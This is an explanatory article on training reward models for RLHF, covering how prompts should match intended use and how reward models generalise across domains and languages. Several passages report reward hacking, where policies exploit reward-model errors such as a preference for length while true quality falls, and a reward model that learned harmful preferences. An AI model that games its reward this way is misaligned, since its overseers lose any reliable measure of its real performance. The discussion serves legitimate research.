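# Choosing prompts for reward model training: matching the use case, and how much data is needed compared with pretraining

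## What is a reward model, and what part do prompts play in training it?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a single number that should be higher when people would like the answer better. The prompt can be a question, an instruction or a conversation so far. Developers use reward models to train and steer language models such as chat assistants, in a family of methods called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The scores stand in for human judgments because people could not read every answer a model writes during training.

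Developers use this roundabout approach because nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question that they could program in directly. But people can usually tell which of two answers is better, and Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that this is far easier than writing a good answer from scratch.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Training a chat model begins with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, the pretraining corpus. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers then collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

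Next, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt, and a labeller marks the better one. The prompt, the two answers and the label together make one comparison, also called a preference pair. The label is only relative, so the comparison is usable even if both answers are wrong, as long as one is less wrong than the other. Some teams ask labellers to rank more than two answers at a time, which produces comparisons quickly (nine answers to one prompt make 36 pairs), but pairs that share a prompt contain much of the same information.

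Developers train the reward model on these comparisons and then put it to use, most often in reinforcement learning. The language model under training, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes an answer. The reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this process tends to find odd answers that score well and read badly, so developers subtract a penalty. The policy maximises the average of

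r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where x is the prompt, y the answer and r the score. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from where they started, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty matters, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), because it keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate.

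A simpler use, best-of-N, needs no further training. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Reward models also help pick out good answers for another round of fine-tuning. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists this use alongside the other two.

### How comparisons become scores

Developers usually build a reward model by adding one small layer to a pretrained language model, as Lambert describes in *Reward Modeling*, another chapter of the textbook. The layer turns the network's internal state at the last token into a single number. If that state is a list of 4,096 numbers, the new layer has about 4,096 weights, compared with billions in the rest of the network. The language model has already learned grammar, facts and what a working Python function looks like before training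 on comparisons begins. That training usually makes just one pass over the comparisons, since further passes risk overfitting.

To get from "the labeller preferred this one" to a number, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952 that also serves for ranking sports teams. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

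Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the reward model scores one answer 1.2 and another 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts about a 73% chance that a labeller will prefer the first answer.

Training compares this prediction with what the labeller did. For a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

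loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the first answer about the jumper and 1.31 if they chose the second. In the second case, training adjusts the scores more strongly, raising the second answer's score and lowering the first's. The entire training objective is the average of this loss over all the comparisons in the dataset.

### What the loss leaves open

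Now add 5 to both scores. They become 6.2 and 5.2, the difference is still 1.0, and the probability is still 0.73. Any other amount would do as well, and the amount can vary from prompt to prompt. Call it f(x), since it depends on the prompt alone:

(r(x, y₁) + f(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + f(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, f(x), cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so no number of these comparisons can determine it. For example, a reward model could score every answer to a coding question near 50 and every poem near −50 without increasing its loss.

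This turns out to be mostly harmless for the policy. Under the KL penalty, Rafailov and colleagues show, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting model's probability of y) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Adding f(x) multiplies this quantity by the same factor for every answer to the prompt, and the factor drops out because the probabilities must sum to one. Adding f(x) doesn't affect best-of-N either, because all N candidates answer the same prompt. However, scores can't be compared across prompts. If an answer about laundry scores 1.2 and a sonnet scores 0.9, that is no reason to think the laundry advice is better of its kind.

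So comparisons determine only the order of answers to the same prompt, and only for prompts in the dataset. The second limit arises because the loss is an average over the comparisons that developers collected. If the dataset has no questions about medication, the loss doesn't depend on how the model scores answers to them. Two reward models that give identical score differences on every training comparison would then have the same loss, even if they ranked answers to medication questions in opposite orders.

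The reward model will still score a medication question, but it does so by generalising from other prompts. Reward models rely on generalisation more than their origin in sports statistics might suggest. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of competing language models. Chatbot Arena had collected 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, enough to estimate each model's strength directly. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons, far fewer than the roughly N log N needed for direct estimation. Learning works only because the network represents each prompt and answer by features that other prompts and answers share. Whether the features it learns from recipes and travel plans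 also distinguish good medical answers from bad ones has to be tested, because the training loss doesn't measure it.

Comparing answers to the same prompt is a convention, and Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in it. A labeller could instead compare answers to different prompts, and then f(x) would no longer cancel, but this would not help with medication questions unless the dataset included some. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, count it among the field's unexamined presumptions that a reward model's only preferences are those in the comparisons. The pretrained network it is built on may bring biases of its own, which would presumably have the most influence where comparisons are missing.

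### Prompts, answers and labels

"Preference data" is a loose term, and it covers decisions that developers can make separately.

One choice in training a reward model is which prompts to use. A dataset's prompt distribution is the share of each kind of prompt in it. For example, 40% might be requests for writing, 30% factual questions, 20% code and 10% other kinds. The prompts people send in real use also have a distribution, which may differ from the dataset's.

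The answers that labellers compare might be on-policy, meaning that the policy itself or a closely related model wrote them, or they might come from a pool of unrelated models, as in several popular public datasets. Lambert reports a widespread working assumption that on-policy answers are best, because each model family has its own writing patterns and the reward model will have to score the policy's answers. He adds that the need for on-policy answers is not well documented.

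The labels can come from paid contractors, ordinary users clicking on the reply they like, or another language model. A single dataset can also mix these sources. Zhong and colleagues describe an early Anthropic system in which a language model supplied the labels for harmlessness and people supplied those for helpfulness. The person who wrote a prompt need not be the one who labels the replies, and may not be the best judge of them, since people tend to reward answers that flatter their own views.

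Training prompts can match the use case even when the answers and labels are poor, and vice versa. A hospital that wants an assistant for patients could collect thousands of real patient questions, but if it has an outdated model answer them and pays anonymous crowdworkers to pick the better replies, the answers and labels might be useless. The hospital could also have excellent doctors compare the current policy's answers to trivia questions, which wouldn't match the use case.

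A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. For a reward model, the shift can likewise be in the prompts or in the responses. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, test the two separately. For a prompt shift, they train on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and test on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with labels from the same group of people. For a response shift, they keep the same kind of prompt but use responses from a different language model. The two shifts can't be fully separated, because changing the prompts also changes the responses. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) uses a similar design, with the shift in the prompt, the response or both. It measures accuracy and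 also calibration, which is whether predictions made with 73% confidence are right about 73% of the time.

### Why training needs prompts twice

Prompts are used at two points in the pipeline but need labels at only one. Training the reward model requires answers to each prompt and a human or machine judgment of those answers, which is the expensive part. Reinforcement learning needs only the prompts, because the policy writes the answers and the reward model scores them. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, it used a separate set of prompts "without any human labels" for reinforcement learning, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

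Developers can also use the same prompts for reward model training and reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a reward model whose training data came from HelpSteer3 (a public set of human preferences), a selection of Chatbot Arena votes and some synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes its reinforcement learning data from the same three collections. Reinforcement learning doesn't need the old answers and labels, because the policy generates new answers and a reward model compares them.

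Using the same prompts to train the reward model and the policy keeps the two prompt distributions similar. Separate sets can diverge, especially since unlabelled prompts are easy to collect and developers may add new kinds when training the policy. The reward model then has to score answers to prompts unlike any in its training data. The KL penalty offers little protection because it limits how far the policy's answers move on a given prompt, not which prompts are used. Best-of-N has the same problem once the product is live, because users choose the prompts.

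### Learned rewards beside rule-checked ones

By 2026, training uses both learned reward models and rewards that a program can check. For example, unit tests can check a function, and a script can compare the answer to a sum with the known result. Training with these checks still needs prompts, but it doesn't need comparisons between responses. Such checks fail for "the vast majority of real-world tasks", according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the criteria-based scoring that has developed to cover those tasks.

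Current systems therefore tend to split their prompts by whether a rule can check the answer. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open language model, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a learned reward model for tasks that no rule can verify. That reward model is generative, meaning it reasons in text about an answer before giving its verdict, but it still trains on preference pairs with a loss much like the one above. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the scalar reward model. For hard-to-check tasks, the policy itself acts as a generative judge, guided by rubrics (written lists of criteria), and DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations.

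*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar reward models, the older design, still did better than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters. But scalar models gained little from growing to 70 billion, while generative models improved a great deal between 7 and 32 billion. For a team that can use a large model, the generative kind now looks like the better choice.

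## Why should the prompts match the intended use?

A reward model is useful if it ranks answers correctly on the prompts people will send to the finished product, but training lowers its error on the prompts developers collected. Improvement on the collected prompts carries over to users' prompts if the two sets are alike. Otherwise, the reward model can improve steadily in training and still rank answers to users' prompts poorly.

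### Two averages of the same errors

Write ℓ(x) for the reward model's expected loss on prompt x, averaged over the answers and labels that go with it. Let p_train(x) be the share of prompt x in the training data and p_use(x) its share in real use. Training pushes down the first of these averages, and developers want the second one to be low:

training loss = E_train[ℓ(x)] = Σ p_train(x) · ℓ(x)

loss in use = E_use[ℓ(x)] = Σ p_use(x) · ℓ(x)

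The losses ℓ(x) are the same in both lines, and only the weights differ.

A reward model's overall accuracy depends on the mix of prompts it is used on. Suppose a reward model picks the answer people prefer on 72% of chat prompts and 58% of coding prompts. In a product where 80% of prompts are chat and 20% are code, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 72 + 0.2 × 58 = 69.2%. In a product with 30% chat and 70% code, its accuracy is 62.2%, which reduces its advantage over random guessing (50%) by more than a third. The mix also determines how much the product would benefit from better training data. Raising accuracy on code by five points would add 1 point overall in the first product and 3.5 points in the second.

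Real reward models have gaps of this size. *DualEval* (2026), a method for comparing language models that relies partly on reward models, checked two of them against human votes. The publicly available one agreed with people on 57.3% of coding pairs and 70.8% of maths pairs. The samples were small (195 and 120 pairs), so each figure could be off by several points. The other, a proprietary model, was more accurate on both but also did better on maths than on code. So part of the gap may exist because people's votes on maths answers are easier to predict, and matching the prompts wouldn't remove that part.

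### What the training loss leaves out

Multiplying and dividing by p_train(x) turns the average over real use into an average over the training data:

E_use[ℓ(x)] = E_train[ (p_use(x) / p_train(x)) · ℓ(x) ]

Statisticians call this importance weighting. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies it to the shift in answers as the policy changes during training, but the identity also holds for prompts. The ratio measures how much the dataset under-represents a prompt. If code makes up 10% of the training data and 70% of use, the ratio for coding prompts is 7, and ordinary training gives each coding error a seventh of the weight it should have.

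The identity fails where p_train(x) is zero, as with the medication questions missing from the dataset in the earlier example. No weight can fix this, because there is no loss on those prompts to multiply. If such questions made up 5% of real use and the reward model ranked the answers to all of them backwards, its overall accuracy would fall by less than 5 points. A developer could easily miss that drop, but the backwards rankings would be dangerous for the people asking.

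Treating this as a matter of prompts alone also assumes that people would prefer the same answer to a prompt wherever it came from. Statisticians use the term covariate shift for cases like this, where the inputs change but the right output for each input stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of two hospitals whose patients differ in age and background, while the same symptoms point to the same disease in both. If doctors and casual users disagree about what a good answer is, choosing better prompts won't resolve that disagreement.

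### Why not just reweight?

Developers could use the formula to train on whatever prompts are easy to get, instead of collecting the right ones, by multiplying each comparison's loss by the ratio. This corrects the average loss but makes the estimate less precise.

Suppose a team has 10,000 comparisons, 9,000 on chat and 1,000 on code, for a product whose use is 30% chat and 70% code. To match that use, the team gives each coding comparison a weight of 7 and each chat comparison a weight of 1/3. A standard rule of thumb estimates how many equally weighted comparisons the reweighted set is worth by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights, which here gives about 2,000. The 1,000 coding labels now carry 70% of the total weight, and any mistaken labels among them are also multiplied by 7.

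Ackermann and colleagues derive a bound on the error of a reweighted reward model. The bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a maximum weight ten times as large requires about a hundred times as much data for the same guarantee. One compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which flattens them and improves stability but adds some bias. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that the best amount of flattening depends on things a developer doesn't know, such as how severe the shift is and how noisy the labels are.

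Prompts are also harder to reweight than answers. Ackermann and colleagues can calculate the ratio for an answer because the old and new policies each assign it a probability. Those probabilities are never zero, so the ratio always exists. But nobody has a formula for the probability that a user will send a given prompt. A developer has to estimate it from a sample of real prompts, and a team with a good sample could instead have people label answers to those prompts.

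### A good answer to one prompt is a bad answer to another

Mismatched prompts can do harm because what makes an answer good depends partly on the task. Some qualities are probably universal, such as being on topic and making sense. But an unexpected turn that improves a short story would ruin a bug fix, and a confident tone that suits a question about capital cities could be dangerous in an answer about drug doses.

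*RMGAP* (2026), a test for reward models, makes the preferred answer depend on the prompt. Each of its 1,097 cases contains four answers in different styles, and each answer is the preferred one for a different version of the prompt. A reward model that always scored the same style highest would be right for only one version in four.

Labelling rules can also vary by topic. For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers that being truthful and harmless usually matters more than being helpful. Labellers could still rank a much more helpful answer first if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was in a high-stakes area such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice. So they could prefer the more helpful but slightly less truthful answer to a question about gardening, but not to one about chest pain. A reward model can't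 learn this difference if its training prompts are all high-stakes or all low-stakes.

People's preferences also differ between public datasets. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured which traits correlate with winning answers. Voters on Chatbot Arena, where people ask whatever they like, favoured structured formatting and longer answers. Participants in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about controversial and value-laden topics, also favoured longer answers, but preferred more polite and less casual language than Arena voters did. Because the participants differed too, the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

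Creative writing is a harder case. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of stories, poems and other pieces that were free of errors and similar in length, but where expert annotators had rated one as more creative. Four standard scalar reward models ranked the experts' choice higher 52.7% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. Reward models reach 95% on tests where the worse answer is unsafe, contains a factual error or ignores the instruction. The training prompts may not explain this gap, since taste is harder to predict than correctness. But *LitBench* (2025), another creative writing benchmark, found that training on preferences from that domain mattered more than model size, which suggests that suitable data would help.

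### Reinforcement learning seeks out the errors

The accuracy discussed so far is accuracy on answers that someone else chose. During reinforcement learning, the policy moves toward whatever scores highest, so some errors are much more harmful than others.

If the invented reward model with 58% accuracy on code makes random mistakes, best-of-N on coding prompts mostly wastes computing power, because the winning answer is only slightly better than a random pick. But if the reward model learned from chat to favor long, friendly explanations, it might prefer a buggy answer with a page of commentary to a correct two-line fix. Its accuracy could still be 58%, because the longer answer is often the better one. Reinforcement learning would then reward length on every coding prompt, and the policy would soon write longer answers than any in the test used to measure that accuracy.

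*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an early demonstration from Atari games. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score fell sharply. Ackermann and colleagues describe the same pattern in language models, where the reward keeps rising but the quality people see stalls or drops.

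In both cases, problems start when the policy moves away from the behaviour the reward model was trained on. But with unfamiliar prompts, the reward model can be wrong even before the policy has moved.

More data of the same kind may not help. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that many different reward functions can fit the same comparisons, even with unlimited data. The survey recommends collecting feedback on examples distributed much like those in deployment, with extra examples that the reward model finds difficult. That mix would not match real use exactly, and rare but risky prompts may also deserve more than their natural share.

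### How InstructGPT got its prompts

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-documented early attempt to train on the prompts of real users. OpenAI already sold access to GPT-3, its pretrained model, through a programming interface (the API). To train a model to follow instructions, it needed examples of the instructions users would give, but customers rarely sent GPT-3 any because it was bad at following them. Instead, they wrote text for it to continue, such as the opening of an essay or a numbered list with two items filled in.

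Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked their labellers to write the first prompts. Some were tasks the labellers invented, some gave an instruction with several worked examples, and others were based on use cases described in applications to the API's waiting list. To protect the applicants' privacy, a separate labeller first turned the applications into vague task descriptions. OpenAI used this material to train a first version of InstructGPT by supervised fine-tuning and released it in beta in early 2021.

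Once customers had a model that followed instructions, they sent it instructions. OpenAI took prompts from the Playground, a web page for trying out its models, where an alert told users that their prompts could be used in training. It left out prompts from customers' finished products because consent was harder to get there. So even this dataset didn't come directly from the use OpenAI was selling, and developers may write different prompts in the Playground from the ones their apps later send.

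The team then cleaned up the collection:

- It removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts that shared a long opening.
- It took at most 200 prompts per user ID (an appendix gives the limit as roughly 200 per organisation).
- It split the data by user, so that nobody whose prompts were in the training set also had prompts in the test set.
- It filtered personally identifiable information out of the training prompts.

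The first two steps deliberately made the dataset less like raw traffic, so that a company that sent the same template 50,000 times would not dominate it. Splitting by user made the test harder, because the model had to handle new customers and not just new prompts from familiar ones.

About four fifths of the reward model's training prompts came from customers and the rest from labellers. Contractors sorted the customers' API prompts into ten use cases. The examples below are paraphrased from ones that OpenAI's researchers wrote to resemble real prompts.

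| Use case | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a story about a bear who befriends a seal |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ways to feel enthusiastic about work again |
| Chat | 8.4% | Play an assistant helping someone cancel a subscription |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a very formal text more light-hearted |
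| Summarisation | 4.2% | Sum up a text for a second-grader |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is |
| Other | 3.5% | Look something up on Google |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Give the moral of the story supplied |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |

This was the use case of one group of customers at one time. Most of them came off a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees and their networks. Over 96% of the data was in English, and very little of it was code. In ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share, coding help made up 19.9% of requests, according to *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (2023). But people who share their conversations aren't typical either. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, puts programming at 4.2% of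 all ChatGPT messages. It also reports that writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages while information-seeking rose from 14% to 24%.

New features also change what people ask for. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026) reports that multimedia requests grew to 7.8% of messages after the company released an image model in April 2026. A set of prompts that matched ChatGPT's use in 2023 would be a poor match now.

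### What the comparison with FLAN and T0 shows

Ouyang and colleagues also tested training on prompts from other sources. FLAN and T0 are large collections of public language-processing tasks, such as classifying reviews or answering questions about a passage, with an instruction added to each. The team fine-tuned the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on each collection. Labellers then compared these models' answers to customer prompts with those of a baseline, the same GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on InstructGPT's demonstrations.

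| Model | How often labellers preferred it to the supervised baseline |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 73.4% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 | 26.8% |

Each figure has a margin of about 2 points. In direct comparisons, labellers chose InstructGPT over FLAN 78% of the time and over T0 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, researchers build public datasets around tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, against 57% for open-ended generation and brainstorming. Second, it is hard for public datasets to be as varied as real users' requests.

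Comparing the table's 73% for InstructGPT with 30% for FLAN overstates the benefit of matched prompts, because InstructGPT had also been through reinforcement learning and the FLAN and T0 models hadn't. The supervised baseline is a fairer comparison. The FLAN and T0 models scored 29.8% and 26.8% against it, where an equal model would score 50%. They did clearly worse than the baseline even though each had trained on about 70 times as many examples. The team had also used InstructGPT's reward model to pick the best version of each, which should have helped them on this test.

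Even so, the baseline's win is only partly evidence for using customers' prompts, because labellers wrote 89% of the prompts in its training data. Those prompts were of roughly the right kind, and some were modelled on the waiting-list applications. This suggests that a team with no users yet can get much of the benefit by imitating real use well. The baseline's demonstrations were also different. They came from the same team of contractors that later judged the results, so the baseline may have won partly because it wrote the way its judges liked.

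The evidence for reward models is even more indirect, because the comparison concerns the prompts for supervised fine-tuning and the team used a single reward model for all its reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of the reward model's prompts, someone would have to train two reward models on equal numbers of comparisons from the same labellers, one on customer prompts and the other on general ones, then train the same policy with each and compare the results on new customer prompts. InstructGPT makes it plausible that matching helps a reward model, but it doesn't measure how much.

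### Can a capable base model do without matching?

The best reason to doubt that matching matters much is that reward models start from pretrained language models, which have already been trained on a great deal of text about code, medicine and poetry. A few thousand comparisons on general prompts might be enough to train such a model to predict what people prefer, even on specialized prompts that the comparisons didn't cover.

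Ackermann and colleagues attribute the harm from distribution shift to misspecification, meaning that no setting of the reward model's weights reproduces human judgments on every prompt. Such a model will make errors somewhere, and the training mix determines where. If the model were flexible enough to be right about every prompt at once, then with enough data, any mix that covered all the kinds of prompt would lead to the same reward model. Larger models presumably come closer to this, so matching the proportions of prompts to the intended use should matter less as models grow. Including at least a few prompts of every important kind should still matter, because flexibility alone doesn't determine how a model will rank answers it has no labels for.

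The evidence from InstructGPT on whether prompts must match the intended use is anecdotal and mixed. The model could answer questions about code and write a story in French, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. But the researchers picked these examples by hand and didn't measure how often the model succeeded, and it often replied in English to instructions in other languages. It also failed on questions with false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few prompts of this sort. These examples all come from the finished policy, so they can't show whether the reward model generalised or the abilities came from GPT-3's pretraining.

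Reward models can transfer what they learn in one domain to another, including harmful preferences. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a reward model that learned from 1,000 medical pairs to prefer harmful answers also preferred them in 97% of legal pairs, but in only 55% of pairs about relationships. A general preference for harmful answers is simpler than the ability to tell which of two careful legal answers is better, and it may transfer more easily. A high score on new examples from the training domain doesn't show how well a reward model will work in other domains, which is why *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) also tests reward models on domains they have never seen.

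## How well does a reward model judge kinds of prompt it was not trained on?

Reward models usually do better than chance on unfamiliar kinds of prompt when one of the two answers is plainly worse. They are much less accurate when the better answer depends on the particular prompt's requirements.

Most of the evidence is about how accurately reward models pick the better of two answers. The highest achievable accuracy can be far below 100%, because people disagree about which answer is better. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement between human labellers of about 63% for English summaries and about the same for chat, so a five-point drop in accuracy on such data is a large loss.

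### Llama 2's two reward models

In 2023 Meta trained two reward models for its chat model Llama 2-Chat, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers to it, and marked how much better the chosen answer was, so clear choices can be separated from close ones. Meta told the safety annotators to concentrate on adversarial prompts, which try to draw out an unsafe answer. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports each reward model's accuracy, in percent, on held-out comparisons of both kinds.

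| Test prompts | Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 62.8 |
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |

On average, the reward model meant for the other kind of prompt was 1.7 points less accurate on safety prompts and 7 points less accurate on helpfulness prompts. These averages understate the gap on clearer pairs, because they include pairs of nearly equal responses, on which both models are close to guessing. On the clearest helpfulness pairs, the safety model was 16 points behind. Touvron and colleagues consider the clear pairs the most important ones for improving the chat model. On another company's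 data, Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons, the safety model scored 55.4% and the helpfulness model 72.0%.

Each reward model had seen some of the other's kind of data, so this is not a pure test of transfer. Meta trained the helpfulness model on all its helpfulness comparisons, combined with equal parts from its safety comparisons and from public datasets. The safety model's data was 90% safety comparisons and 10% helpfulness comparisons. That difference probably explains much of the asymmetry in the results. The 10% helped, especially on pairs where both answers were safe, but not enough to make the safety model a good judge of helpfulness.

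Meta had started with about 1.5 million public comparisons, more than two thirds of them from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, while it began collecting its own. The team kept the public data in the mix because it saw no negative transfer, meaning no sign that this data made the reward models worse on Meta's own comparisons. It also hoped the variety would make the reward models harder for the policy to exploit. Touvron and colleagues give no figures for the lack of negative transfer. They added the public data to more than a million comparisons of their own, so the result supports mixing general comparisons with matched ones, but doesn't show that general ones would have been enough alone.

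### Adapting a general reward model to one domain

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, trained reward models first on general comparisons and then on domain-specific ones. For the domain-specific comparisons, they had ChatGPT answer the same 13,000 instructions as a researcher, a corporate manager, a poet and a talk show host. The domains differ only in which of these answers is preferred. For example, the researcher's answer is always preferred in the academic domain, and the host's in the entertainment domain.

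Reward models with 7 billion parameters, each trained only on one domain's comparisons, averaged 77.9% accuracy on their own domains across the four domains. Training first on about 91,000 general comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness raised the average to 83.1%, which is nearly a quarter fewer errors. General comparisons were therefore a useful start even for domains with distinct preferences. Adding two more public datasets to the general stage didn't help further, as the average was then 82.2%.

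Accuracy on the general comparisons fell as the reward model learned a domain. Starting from the larger general set reduced this loss, as did training the model to also predict the text of the preferred answers. With a small weight on this second objective, average domain accuracy barely changed (82.9%) and the reward model kept much more of its general accuracy. A weight ten times larger noticeably reduced domain accuracy.

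These domains are probably easier than real ones. For example, a reward model for contract lawyers would have to learn something subtler than a tone of voice. ChatGPT's imitation of a talk show host is easy to recognise, and entertainment had the highest accuracy of the domains (88.3%).

### Shifted prompts against shifted answers

Unlike Cheng and colleagues, who changed the standard and kept the prompts, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* keeps roughly the same standard but changes the language. It starts with English posts and pairs of English summaries like those in the reward model's training data, then uses machine translation to put the posts, the summaries or both into French, German or Spanish. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

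| Post (prompt) | Summaries (answers) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Shifting the answers lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, more than three times the drop from shifting the prompts. The reward model's confidence also became less well calibrated when the answers changed, but not when the prompts were translated. Consistent with this result, Touvron and colleagues at Meta collected fresh comparisons from the latest version of the chat model before each new round of training, to keep up with its changing answers.

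This evidence is too limited to show that prompts hardly matter. Translating a post changes its language but not what makes a good summary of it, so this is a mild prompt shift. Machine translation may also have introduced errors into the summaries that made the better and worse ones harder to tell apart. The evidence also comes from a single small reward model from 2023.

A second experiment in the same work suggests a less comforting reason why changing the prompt had little effect. The researchers randomly inserted, deleted and replaced varying numbers of words in the prompts. Even when the prompt was completely random, accuracy fell less than they expected. A reward model that can often pick the better summary without a readable post must be judging the summaries largely by themselves, perhaps by how fluent or complete they are. Its accuracy therefore changes little with the prompt, but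 such a model is unreliable when the prompt determines which answer is better.

### Across languages

Studies of whole training runs also find that a change of language does limited harm. Wu and colleagues trained reward models in one language and used them to improve a language model's answers in another. They tested summaries in six languages and chat in three, using best-of-N for both tasks and also reinforcement learning for summaries. In the most successful cases, human judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's more than 70% of the time. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) reports similar transfer between languages and calls English preference data a "lingua franca" for reward models.

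Surprisingly, a reward model trained on a different language from the policy's sometimes produced a better policy than one trained on the same language. Wu and colleagues suspect that every reward model picks up quirks of its training data, such as giving higher scores to certain words. A policy that writes in the same language can learn to overuse those words, but one that writes in another language rarely produces them. The direct evidence for this is thin, because word counts explained almost as much of the variation in scores when reward models judged other languages (63%) as when they judged their own (65%).

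The reward models in these experiments were not very accurate in the new languages. Most did only modestly better than simple baselines, and for chat they sometimes did worse than a rule that picks answers by length. They were still useful, partly because the labels were so noisy that accuracy in the low 60s was close to human agreement. Accuracy was also a poor predictor of usefulness. For summaries, the accuracy of a source language's reward model in the target language had almost no relation to how much that model improved the policy there (a rank correlation of 0.1, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

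A good summary in English is usually still good in Spanish, and the transfer depends on this. Wu and colleagues expect less transfer on tasks where cultures judge answers differently. They also tested only languages with plenty of text to learn from, so the results may not hold for a reward model whose source language has little, such as Quechua.

### From Python problems to US history

Changing the subject of the prompts is a harder test than changing their language. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 distribution shifts for *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, each with one dataset for training and another for testing. Some shifts are just large changes of topic, and the results on these look excellent. For example, a 30-billion-parameter reward model trained on Python programming problems picked the right answer to US history questions 84% of the time.

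Clymer and colleagues tested the most natural explanation, that the reward model had learned to check whether an answer does what the prompt asks, and it did not hold up. They used distribution shifts designed to expose other explanations. In one dataset, the prompt forbids something, such as answering in capital letters, but mentions that the model would receive $100 for doing it. Reward models often scored the answer that broke this rule higher. They also preferred accurate answers when the prompt explicitly asked for inaccurate ones, and they favoured answers that repeated common human misconceptions.

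The reward models seemed to favour text that resembles the internet. The researchers compared them with a crude rule that needs no training on comparisons: choose the answer with the lower perplexity, meaning the one that the pretrained language model predicts better. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of test examples, but with the correct answer on only 66%. The rule works fairly well on ordinary questions, because there are many ways to get an answer wrong and wrong answers tend to read oddly, but it fails when the right answer is the unusual one.

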